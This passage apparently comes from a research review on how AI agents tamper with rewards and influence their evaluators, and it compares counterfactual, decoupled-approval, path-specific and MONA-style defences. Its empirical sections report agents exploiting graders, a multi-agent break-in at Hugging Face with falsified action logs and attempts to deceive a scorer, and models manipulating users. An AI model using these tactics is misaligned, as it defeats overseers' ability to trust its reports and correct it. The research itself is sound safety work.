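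In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes four moves fetching an answer it can already predict, because it gets full credit for the money only after hearing "banker". In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because Armstrong and colleagues took its standard as the correct one. It shows how much worse an agent can do under an influenceable standard when the default policy is right, but it can't show how to find that policy.

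A counterfactual agent may still have an incentive to affect its evaluators in order to learn what they would have decided. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could even forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences.

### Why balance in expectation is not enough

A weaker requirement, called the unriggable condition, is only that the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. This doesn't stop the chess agent from swapping its reward functions before the coin toss and then losing on purpose.

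Suppose each game is worth 1 point, and the agent wins 50% of its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose. The swap then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99. Before the toss, the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win rather than a black win is one half, with or without the swap, so the process is balanced. But this average doesn't show which reward function goes with which side. After the swap, the agent is rewarded for a black win exactly when it is playing white.

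The counterfactual method prevents this if the default policy leaves the reward functions alone. The coin then determines both the side and the reward function, and the swap does not affect the agent's reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to favour the unriggable condition. Every unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every complete history. Every policy has the same value under both processes, so both lead to the same best behaviour.

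The equivalent process can contain some odd reward functions, however. Take the case where each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", and write B and D for the two reward functions. In the equivalent process that Armstrong and colleagues construct, the reward function is 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and an even mixture if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would say, so the average is

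½(1.5B − 0.5D) + ½(0.5B + 0.5D) = B,

as it was in the original process.

The theorem also covers the chess agent. Some uninfluenceable process therefore gives each policy the same value as the chess agent's process does, and losing on purpose is still the best policy. A process that the agent can't influence is only as good as its rule for linking environments to reward functions. Unriggability does guarantee that the agent's best policy is never certain to do worse than some other policy by every possible standard.

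### Judging plans by the present standard

Everitt and colleagues analyse a simpler proposal, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. At each moment, the agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores those futures with the reward function it has now, whereas an ordinary agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force at that time.

Suppose in March the factory's scorecard counts both wear and corrosion. The agent could persuade the managers to drop corrosion from the scorecard in June and then neglect it. By December's scorecard, this plan would earn 10 points and full maintenance would earn 8. By March's scorecard, the same plan would earn only 5, so an agent that plans in March by March's scorecard has no reason to lobby for the change. When the managers revise the scorecard, the agent starts planning by the new one.

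This creates a new problem if the agent anticipates that its standard will change. In the diagram, the agent's action in March affects June's scorecard, which affects the agent's actions after June, which in turn affect the state of the plant. The agent judges that state by March's standard, so it can gain by preventing the managers from correcting the scorecard. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if it will always follow the present standard. The agent then has no reason to seek or resist a correction, although it may waste effort on work that it later reverses.

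They illustrate the difference with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change its settings directly. An ordinary agent does best by changing the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function and anticipates changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores future changes doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

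These results hold only if the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A factory scorecard isn't private if production managers read it and run the machines differently as a result.

The present standard can also be applied to false evidence. An agent could score well on March's scorecard by moving a vibration sensor, without changing the scorecard itself. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the machines, since an agent that has moved a sensor may still know that the bearing is worn. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent has gathered enough evidence to form them.

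*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working algorithm. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. If those estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the algorithm rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

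Opryshko and colleagues tested the algorithm in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while agents using the algorithm did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the algorithm needs initial data that contain no reward hacking, and the main tests used the true rules of each environment to predict what the two copies would do. The factory would need maintenance records from a period when nobody was influencing the panel, and an accurate simulator of the plant.

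### Asking about a different action

Under decoupled approval, the agent can still influence the supervisor, but the action that does so is chosen separately from the one that training reinforces. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

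For example, suppose a repair deserves a rating of 5 and a flattering letter deserves 2, but sending the letter raises every rating the engineer gives that day by 10. If the engineer rates the action the agent takes, the repair gets 5 and the letter gets 12. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and asks the engineer to rate an action picked independently of the one it took. Whichever action the engineer rates, the agent has sent the letter half the time, which adds 5 points to the average rating. The repair then averages 10 and the letter 7, so the repair keeps its true lead of 3 points.

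In the diagram, the action taken affects the engineer's mood, which in turn affects the rating. The question affects the rating separately and has no connection to the mood. The amount the mood adds to the rating therefore has the same average for every question, and it cancels out of the expected policy-gradient update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The table gives results for ordinary RL and for the policy-gradient versions of approval.

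| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks by accident at a rate of about 6%. Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, which, as in MONA, gave no credit for later steps. Decoupling removed most of what remained. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. For most methods, the results are averages of only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the tests did not involve a fallible human supervisor.

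The method can fail if taking an action raises the ratings of that kind of action but not of others. Suppose the agent argues in its letters that letters are valuable, which raises the ratings of letters by 10 and leaves the ratings of repairs unchanged. If the agent sends letters with probability p, their average rating is 2 + 10p, which exceeds the repair's 5 once p is above 30%. An agent that sent letters less often than that would learn to send fewer, while one that sent them more often would learn to send more. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might still hold when such actions are rare enough, but they did not prove it.

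### Leaving out effects that run through the evaluator

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a general method that includes the other three as special cases. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. People's political beliefs are one example, and the opinions of the factory's panel could be another.

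Before the change, arrows run from the agent's action to the machines and to the panel, from the machines to the panel, and from both to the reward. The method removes the arrows that lead from the action and the machines into the panel. The developer then computes the reward from two different worlds. The machines are in the state that the agent's action would produce, while the panel has the opinions it would have had after a default action. In symbols, the agent maximises

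U(a, Z_d),

where a is its action and Z_d is the delicate state that would have followed the default action d.

The designers can estimate Z_d by simulating a trusted default policy, by assuming a rule for how opinions normally change, or by holding opinions at their current value. The counterfactual method uses a default policy, and judging plans by the present standard holds the reward function fixed. In decoupled approval, the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

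In a small example, an agent can take a long path for 1 point or a short path for 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns no extra reward and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The factory's agent might likewise take advantage of a panel that had become lenient by accident, even if its letters had caused the leniency.

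Another experiment simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shift towards whatever they see. The new objective reduced the change in tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But tastes changed even when the recommendations were completely random. Similarly, a panel that reads confident letters every month may change its mind even if the agent has no incentive to change it. Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They say that stability is also an unacknowledged assumption of earlier methods of this kind.

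The two-world calculation is also hard to check. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect it needs, because the same change in the machines affects the reward both directly and through the panel. A simulation can give the panel one history and the machines another, but in a real factory both share the same history.

### A year in the factory

Over a year, the assumption most likely to fail first is that somebody can predict what the panel would have thought under the default policy. In January the default policy is easy to write down, and the real plant is still close to what it would have been under that policy. Suppose that under the default policy a pump would have seized in July, and the panel would then have put reliability above cost. The real agent replaces the pump in June, so nothing breaks down and the panel still cares mainly about cost. The counterfactual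 method then requires judging December's machines by the views the panel would have held after a breakdown that never happened. An engineer can estimate when the old pump would have failed, but nobody can observe how the panel would have reacted.

The owner could partly avoid this by appointing a second panel that receives sensor logs but never hears from the agent, and training the agent only on that panel's verdicts. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar scheme for question-answering systems, which are never trained on the answers a supervisor reads. The second panel would also provide real examples of opinions formed without the letters. But the agent would still choose which machines to inspect.

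Decoupled approval doesn't require a model of the panel, but the engineer must rate work that the agent may not carry out, and may never learn whether those ratings were right. Months of cheerful letters are also unlikely to raise every rating equally. If the letters make the engineer care more about cost, the ratings will favour cheap repairs over expensive ones, and the bias will no longer cancel out.

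Planning by the present scorecard would probably last longest, because it doesn't need a default policy or answers about actions the agent didn't take. But it would preserve any mistake in the scorecard until somebody corrected it, and it wouldn't protect the sensor logs.

If the agent's reward no longer depended on its influence over the panel's beliefs, the agent would also lose the reward for correctly explaining a harmless alarm, so the developer would have to reward accurate reports in some other way.

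### Tests on language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test any of the four constructions on language-model agents. MONA's experiments used language models, but MONA doesn't remove the incentive to influence the immediate approval.

The closest related method makes a model's own answers resist pressure. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave small models evidence about a hidden fact and then had a user disagree with them. When the user offered no new evidence, a 7-billion-parameter model still changed its answer 77% of the time. Their method also runs the model on a prompt that keeps all the evidence but removes the pressure, then adjusts the model's internal activity in the pressured run to match. In 300 test cases, this made the model resist pressure and respond to real evidence almost perfectly. A faster version that doesn't need the second prompt resisted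 pressure only 73% of the time.

An AI evaluator might use the same method to read the factory agent's letters without being swayed by their tone. But somebody would have to write the version without the pressure, and Yang and Yeung note that this is harder when one passage contains both pressure and evidence. A sentence that calls a rising vibration level normal may be useful information, reassurance or both.

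Two other papers suggest that removing an incentive to tamper may not be enough for language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of safety gridworlds to text and found that leading models exploited flawed rewards without any training on the tasks. RL didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a high-reward strategy before discovering the safe one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions. They did so less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour. Making tampering worthless removes the incentive to learn it, but may not be enough to stop a model that already tampers, which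 may need an incentive against it.

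## Whether feedback from outcomes restores the incentive to manipulate

Liang et al. and Farquhar et al. disagree about whether an evaluator should see outcomes. Liang et al. treat outcomes as the remedy when an agent has corrupted the evaluator's forecast. Farquhar et al. describe RLHS as a way to reduce flattery, which takes only one step, and argue that hindsight feedback can reward multi-step hacks. They would keep foresight feedback and deal with flattery by other means, such as scalable oversight methods, which help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone.

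Suppose the factory's agent has three plans for a worn pump, and the engineers will later measure success only by the pump's vibration log.

| Plan | True value | Rating based on a forecast | Rating after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Make a cheap fix and describe it persuasively | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Skip the repair and move the sensor | 2 | 2 | 9 |

An engineer who rates the plans in advance prefers the cheap fix, because the agent has described it well. If the engineer waits a year, they avoid that mistake but prefer the plan that moved the sensor, because its vibration log looks excellent. They don't choose the best plan in either case. Training on forecasts would teach the agent to write persuasive proposals, and training on outcomes would teach it to move sensors.

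A rating based on a forecast can contain two errors. The forecast may differ from the later measurement, and the measurement may differ from the true value. For the cheap fix, the forecast is 6 points too high and the measurement is right. For the moved sensor, the forecast is 7 points below the measurement, which is itself 7 points too high, so the two errors cancel. The engineer rates this plan correctly only because they didn't foresee that moving the sensor would inflate the measurement. Showing them the outcome removes the forecasting error from both ratings, so they rate the cheap fix correctly but overrate the moved sensor by 7 points.

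### When a frozen model makes the decision

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval in their loan task, where an agent summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it. The MONA agent had written neutral summaries when an AI rater scored each one. The researchers then had a frozen model, which did not learn during training, read the summary and make the loan decision. The score for that decision replaced the rater's score as the approval for the summary.

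This arrangement gives the agent no reason to coordinate with its later self, because a different, frozen model makes the later decision. But the agent still quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The researchers confirmed this with the same nationality swap as in the main experiment.

One-step training doesn't prevent this. Suppose the frozen model earns an average score of 0.4 from neutral summaries, the most it can get without nationality. If slanted summaries let it match 85% of the labels, its average score rises to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so the agent immediately earns 0.3 more approval on average by slanting a summary. It doesn't need credit for later rewards, because the approval already includes the result of the later decision.

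One could object that this is a single-step hack, because the agent takes one step and a fixed reader takes the other. The test resembles only the early part of the main loan experiment, when the ordinary RL agent's summaries swayed any similar model. It can't show whether outcome-based approval would also lead to the private code the agent later developed, because the frozen model never learns to read one. For the factory's owner, swaying typical readers is probably the greater worry, since the agent writes to people who don't share a code with it.

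### What hiding the conversation protects

The loan test is relevant to RLHS because it meets RLHS's requirement that the agent's words affect the outcome only through the person's decision. The researchers fixed the correct label for each application in advance, so a summary could change what the frozen model decided but not whether "accept" was the right answer. The agent still learned to cheat, because the labels rewarded the use of nationality.

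A simulated customer in RLHS plays the same role as the frozen model. The customer reads what the chatbot wrote and makes a choice, and a separate source determines how good the choice was. The designers wanted the chatbot to steer the customer towards a television with the right resolution, whereas the loan agent is discriminating when it steers its reader towards accepting Welsh applicants. The outcome is equally independent in both cases, but they differ in what the outcome measure rewards.

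RLHS also produced a mild case of this problem when the chatbot hid a cheaper dishwasher from its customer. Liang and colleagues found that giving the customer complete information about the outcome brought satisfaction and true utility closer together, but nobody can give a factory's owner complete information about how long a pump will last.

Withholding the agent's words from the simulator also doesn't stop the agent from exploiting whatever the simulator contains. If the simulator includes the sensor's position, it will correctly predict that moving the sensor lowers the readings, even if it never receives the agent's letters. An accurate, independent simulation would then recommend the third plan in the table.

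Each group has good evidence about the problem it set out to solve. Liang and colleagues showed that outcomes can correct false expectations when real people make the choices. However, their chatbots had no sensors to move, and each customer made only one purchase. Farquhar and colleagues showed that an outcome score can teach an agent to manipulate a reader. But the approval in their language-model experiments came from AI raters with narrow instructions, so those experiments didn't test how far a persuasive agent could distort a human overseer's forecasts.

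### Why a more accurate simulator may be less safe

Farquhar and colleagues consider approval based on forecasts safer than approval based on results. They rank three ways of using results, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the score becomes the approval.
2. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer rates the consequences.
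3. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer uses the final reward to work out the approval as ordinary RL would.

The last method is equivalent to ordinary RL. RLHS is probably closest to having the overseer finish the task, because a person acts on the agent's advice before the simulator produces a result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that when the overseer finishes the task, an agent can take the first step of a hack and nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing it, as the loan agent did with the frozen model.

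With a perfect simulator, letting the agent finish the task creates much the same incentives as ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator is somewhat safer, because the agent gains nothing by exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. If the factory's simulator predicts the panel's verdict only from the state of the machines, the agent has no incentive to write reassuring letters. A better simulator would predict that such letters make the verdict more favorable, which would restore the incentive.

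Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as models get better at prediction. That is likely if the evaluator sees what the owner cares about. If the evaluator sees only a flawed measure of it, a more accurate simulator also makes the flaw easier to exploit.

Prediction markets raise the same difficulty. The January 2025 version of the MONA paper allowed them as a source of approval, despite the risk that traders would reward a hack the overseer had missed. The researchers were later stricter, saying that an overseer should not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to see the future and then rate it. They want to limit feedback about the future to routes that a trusted person can imagine and approve of.

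A market price doesn't show why a plan is likely to succeed. If traders give a maintenance plan a 90% chance of a high score, the engineer learns only that it will probably succeed by the chosen measure. Traders who know the reason have no incentive to share it.

The owner could instead ask traders whether the plan will succeed by acceptable means. Somebody would still have to settle that question at the end of the year, and traders would be predicting that person's answer. If the person is likely to miss the moved sensor, the market price would reflect that likely mistake as well as the condition of the pump.

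### A small test of learned approval

The approval in the original camera experiment came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. Heath reproduced the simpler version of that experiment and then replaced the perfect approval with learned approximations. To compare ordinary RL with MONA using neural-network agents, Heath used data released with the original paper rather than training the agents again.

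The learned approval came from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
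| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, so it apparently failed to push even one box into the hole in most runs. An agent that can't push in one box is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Heath makes the same point, and asks whether MONA prevented the hack or the approval was too poor for the agent to learn anything from it.

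The agents also had very little training. The best one had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from a single run. More training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

Heath's approver also had an advantage that real overseers may lack, because its second classifier learned from examples of hacking, and a MONA overseer need not be able to recognise hacking. Heath proposes testing approval based on simulated outcomes in future work, so this study doesn't yet bear directly on the dispute with RLHS. It mainly shows how much of MONA's success in the camera experiment depended on perfect approval.

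### Good moves that look bad

If overseers can't use outcomes, they may reject good actions they don't understand. The standard example is AlphaGo's Move 37, the winning move that looked like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a human overseer could not have predicted how useful the move would be, so training on approval given in advance would probably have taught AlphaGo not to play it.

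The factory may have similar moves. Suppose a fourth plan for the pump is to run it at an unusual speed that avoids a damaging resonance. Its true value is 10, but the engineer rates it at 4 because it looks like misuse. An agent trained on outcome feedback would learn the plan's value, while one trained on the engineer's forecasts would learn to avoid the plan.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Go is unusual because its rules define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most real work, a strange plan with a high score might be a discovery, or it might have led to an unfamiliar situation where the measure no longer works. They doubt that people can always tell which has happened. In the pump example, running at an odd speed and moving the sensor both produce an excellent vibration log.

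They compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight tries to widen the spotlight, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. An agent could also widen it by explaining a new strategy to its supervisors. If the factory's agent explained the resonance and the engineer could check the calculation, the engineer might raise the rating from 4 to 9. But the same freedom to explain helped the cheap fix get a 9. The value of explanations therefore depends on whether overseers can check them, which is harder for the strategies that people find most surprising.

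### What judges gain from seeing the whole run

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (the study with the mug and the microwave) provides the clearest measurements of how much worse an AI judge performs without hindsight. It tested six models as agents and as judges on simulated household tasks. One of the models, JEV, is a commercial model that answers questions by choosing among options and giving each a probability.

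As an agent, JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks that involved placing two objects in any order, but only 14.7% of those that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. It tended to place the object too early. In situations likely to prompt this mistake, JEV assigned only 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards the necessary first step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, that share rose to 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the necessary step, but the easier placement step interfered with choosing it. A general reminder to consider dependencies barely helped any of the six models.

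The same models were better at recognising such steps afterwards. The researchers took runs that had eventually succeeded from these situations and asked whether the first action had helped. All six models improved when they saw the whole run instead of only the run so far, with JEV's average score for that action rising from 0.41 to 0.59.

Seeing the whole run helped JEV identify useful actions only when it was asked whether each action had helped. It then scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, the difference was only 0.05, because the answer was the same for every action in the run.

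The study then used JEV's scores to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each action's score, halved the result, and added it to GRPO's usual advantage. An action that scored 0.76 in a group with an average of 0.50 therefore got an extra 0.13. The table gives the trained model's success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop.

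| What JEV saw | What JEV had to judge | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| The run so far | Whether the task would succeed | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| The run so far | Whether the action helped | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| The whole run | Whether the task would succeed | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| The whole run | Whether the action helped | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight gave the best results, but most of the improvement came from a judge that saw only the run so far. In each environment, hindsight added about 4 percentage points over the best result without it. On the household tasks that required steps in a certain order, it added at least 6.9 points. Hindsight helped most where an action's value depended on what came later, which fits Liang and colleagues' argument.

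These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Each average comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The figures without JEV come from an earlier paper.

The study also provides little evidence about manipulation. A program checks whether a mug is hot and in the right place, so the measured outcome is close to the true one, and the main results report success rates rather than attempts to influence the judge. Every version also kept the final outcome reward, so none of them used MONA. The tasks lasted at most 30 actions, whereas in work that takes months, a judge who sees the whole run also sees months of the agent's messages. MONA's theorem doesn't apply to such a judge because later events affect the rating.

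### How good the forecasts need to be

Farquhar and colleagues say the choice depends on how much an unfamiliar strategy could help or harm, and how likely the agent is to learn each kind. A rough calculation makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose each task has one good plan worth 10 and another worth nothing. An overseer's forecast picks the good plan 65% of the time, for an average of 6.5. Outcome feedback picks it 95% of the time, for an average of 9.5, except in a fraction h of tasks where the agent finds a hack that causes a loss of L. The two methods are equally good when

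9.5(1 − h) − Lh = 6.5, which gives h = 3/(9.5 + L).

If a hack causes a loss of 10, outcome feedback is better than approval as long as hacks occur in fewer than about 15% of tasks. If the loss is 100, the limit is about 2.7%. Better forecasts lower these limits, to about 7.7% and 1.4% when the overseer is right 80% of the time. The calculation slightly favours approval because it is based on the assumption that approval never leads to a hack.

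Some evidence on forecasting is discouraging. Ni and colleagues' model correctly predicted where Polymarket prices would move within an hour only about 60% of the time, and highly rated advice in Gong and colleagues' simulation served investors slightly worse than simple rules did. Neither result measures how well an experienced engineer can predict how long a pump will last, which may be much easier than predicting a market.

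More information doesn't always improve a judgment. In the mug example, JEV's score for the premature trip to the cabinet rose from 0.79 to 0.90 once it was shown the result, because the mug was now in the right place. Even when shown the whole run, it scored this useless step 0.60, higher than the 0.50 it gave to going to the microwave. MONA lets an overseer see an action's immediate result, but judgments made at that point may be the most misleading.

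Developers could instead use outcomes to train the overseers. Under MONA, overseers may not use the actual result of the action they are rating, but engineers could study last year's pumps before rating this year's plans. The agent's reward for a new plan would still be set before the plan's result was known. But if the old records include pumps with moved sensors, the engineers may learn to approve of moving sensors. Unlike with an automatic reward, they would at least have a chance to ask why moving the sensors seemed to work.

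### An experiment that could decide the question

Neither group's experiments contain both a persuadable overseer and an outcome measure that an agent can exploit over several steps. A better test would put both in the same task. It could use a simulated factory where the researchers know the true wear on every machine, but the evaluators see only sensor readings and the agent's reports. The agent would need three opportunities:

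- It can make a false claim that improves the forecast for a bad plan.
- It can move a sensor early in the run and profit from neglect later.
- It can use an unusual maintenance method that works well but looks wrong to most engineers.

The researchers should vary what evaluators see separately from how training assigns credit. Evaluators could see a proposal alone, an outcome simulated without using the agent's words, or the actual outcome in the test factory. Training could credit each action with only its own rating, or with all later ratings too. This gives six combinations, including MONA, a version of RLHS and ordinary RL. Human engineers should supply at least some of the ratings, and nobody should tell them about the sensor trick.

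The most informative comparison would vary the accuracy of the simulator and the quality of the outcome measure independently. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, a more accurate simulator will lead the agent to move sensors more often when the measure is flawed, even if training credits only one step at a time. If Liang and colleagues' approach works more generally, feedback from simulated outcomes should lead to fewer false claims and better-maintained machines than feedback from forecasts, at least when the measure's flaws are small. Both predictions could be correct, and the experiment would then show how good the measure must be for simulated outcomes to be safer than forecasts.

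The researchers would also have to train every agent until it could do the basic maintenance, to avoid the ambiguity in Heath's results. They should repeat each training run several times and test each agent often. Finding no hacks in 300 independent tests would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1%. The calculation above suggests that even a rate that low could matter if a single hack is harmful enough. To find out whether the agent's words had influenced a rating, they could rewrite its reports while leaving the machines unchanged, much as Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on a loan application.

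## Whether agents influence their evaluation in practice

An agent may have an incentive to influence its evaluator and never act on it, so the factory's owner can't judge from theory alone how much to worry. Agents clearly exploit automated graders during a run, and models learn to influence people who rate them immediately. The evidence on whether an agent would spend months preparing for an evaluation far in the future is thin and indirect.

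### Exploiting a grader during a run

Some cheating results from an experiment's own training. In MONA's test-writing experiment, for example, ordinary RL taught the agent to write trivial tests. Commercial agents also cheat when nobody is training them. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects, such as building a C compiler or a copy of a chat service, that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs in total, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Most projects came with tests that the agents could use as they worked, but hidden checks determined whether they succeeded.

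An AI model then helped to audit the complete record of each run. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the checks or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the finished work contained a deliberate way round the checks. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 projects and finished at least one in 10 of them. None of the 132 finished exploits earned a reward.

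On the same projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Long tasks give agents time to cheat, but how often they do depends heavily on the model.

Attempted exploits also used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest work on the same project. Suppose honest work succeeds 25% of the time and an exploit uses a fifth as many tokens. For the same number of tokens, exploits would then produce more successes than honest work if more than 5% of them got past the checks. None of the known exploits in this benchmark did, but Desai and colleagues had put unusual effort into its defences, including instructing an agent to cheat so that it would find weaknesses.

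The audit could find only exploits that left a trace in the record or set off one of the checks. It would have counted an undetected exploit as an honest success, so the 10.2% is a minimum and the zero doesn't prove that every exploit failed.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games so that a program could record each time a model used one. In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The models remembered the earlier games in a series and could find the answer if they looked for it. They often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this version of the game.

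The result doesn't show that cheating once makes a model more inclined to cheat again, although Roth and colleagues call cheating "addictive". If a model were willing to cheat in half of the series and unwilling in the other half, perhaps because of how it interpreted the rules, nearly every first offence would be followed by another even if the first had no effect. A model that has found the answers once can also find them more easily the next time. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who employs an agent for a year, because an agent with a memory has many chances to find a weakness and can exploit it for the rest of the year.

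In most of the games, models cheated more as the task became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling the models they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under this pressure.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

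Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept. But they believed an AI model would also read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They therefore put most of their joint effort into making an improper answer look legitimate. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

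OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents spent days trying to deceive a judge that did not exist. They could probably have passed by submitting the answers they already had. This is an example of what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. It also suggests that an agent might try to influence a factory panel because of a rule it only imagines, and that keeping the real rules secret might not prevent this.

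At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of them, mostly as tests. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators relied on the same kind of record to learn what had happened, so tampering aimed at a scorer can mislead human overseers too. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed.

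Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some arranged for news about the scoring to reach the group after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because the agents that recruited them looked for others that were nearly out of time or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

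The investigation covered only about a week at one company, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Even so, the records show agents working for days to influence an evaluation, much longer than any run in *SWE-Marathon*.

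### Influencing people

The agents at OpenAI reasoned about an automated scorer, whereas evidence that models learn to influence people comes mainly from training on people's ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, for example by encouraging a harmful habit that the user wanted to continue. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and the models behaved normally with the rest.

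An audit can easily miss this kind of behaviour. If a model manipulates one user in 50, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of missing all the manipulated users. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Simulated users can be easier to manipulate than real ones, so this experiment left open whether real people would be manipulated in the same way. Later evidence suggests that they would. In the 2025 human study of RLHS, real people gave good ratings to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback but regretted most of their purchases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users'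 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

These cases show that training an agent on human approval can lead it to influence the people rating it. But they gave those ratings during or soon after a conversation, so the cases don't show an agent changing someone's standards over a year.

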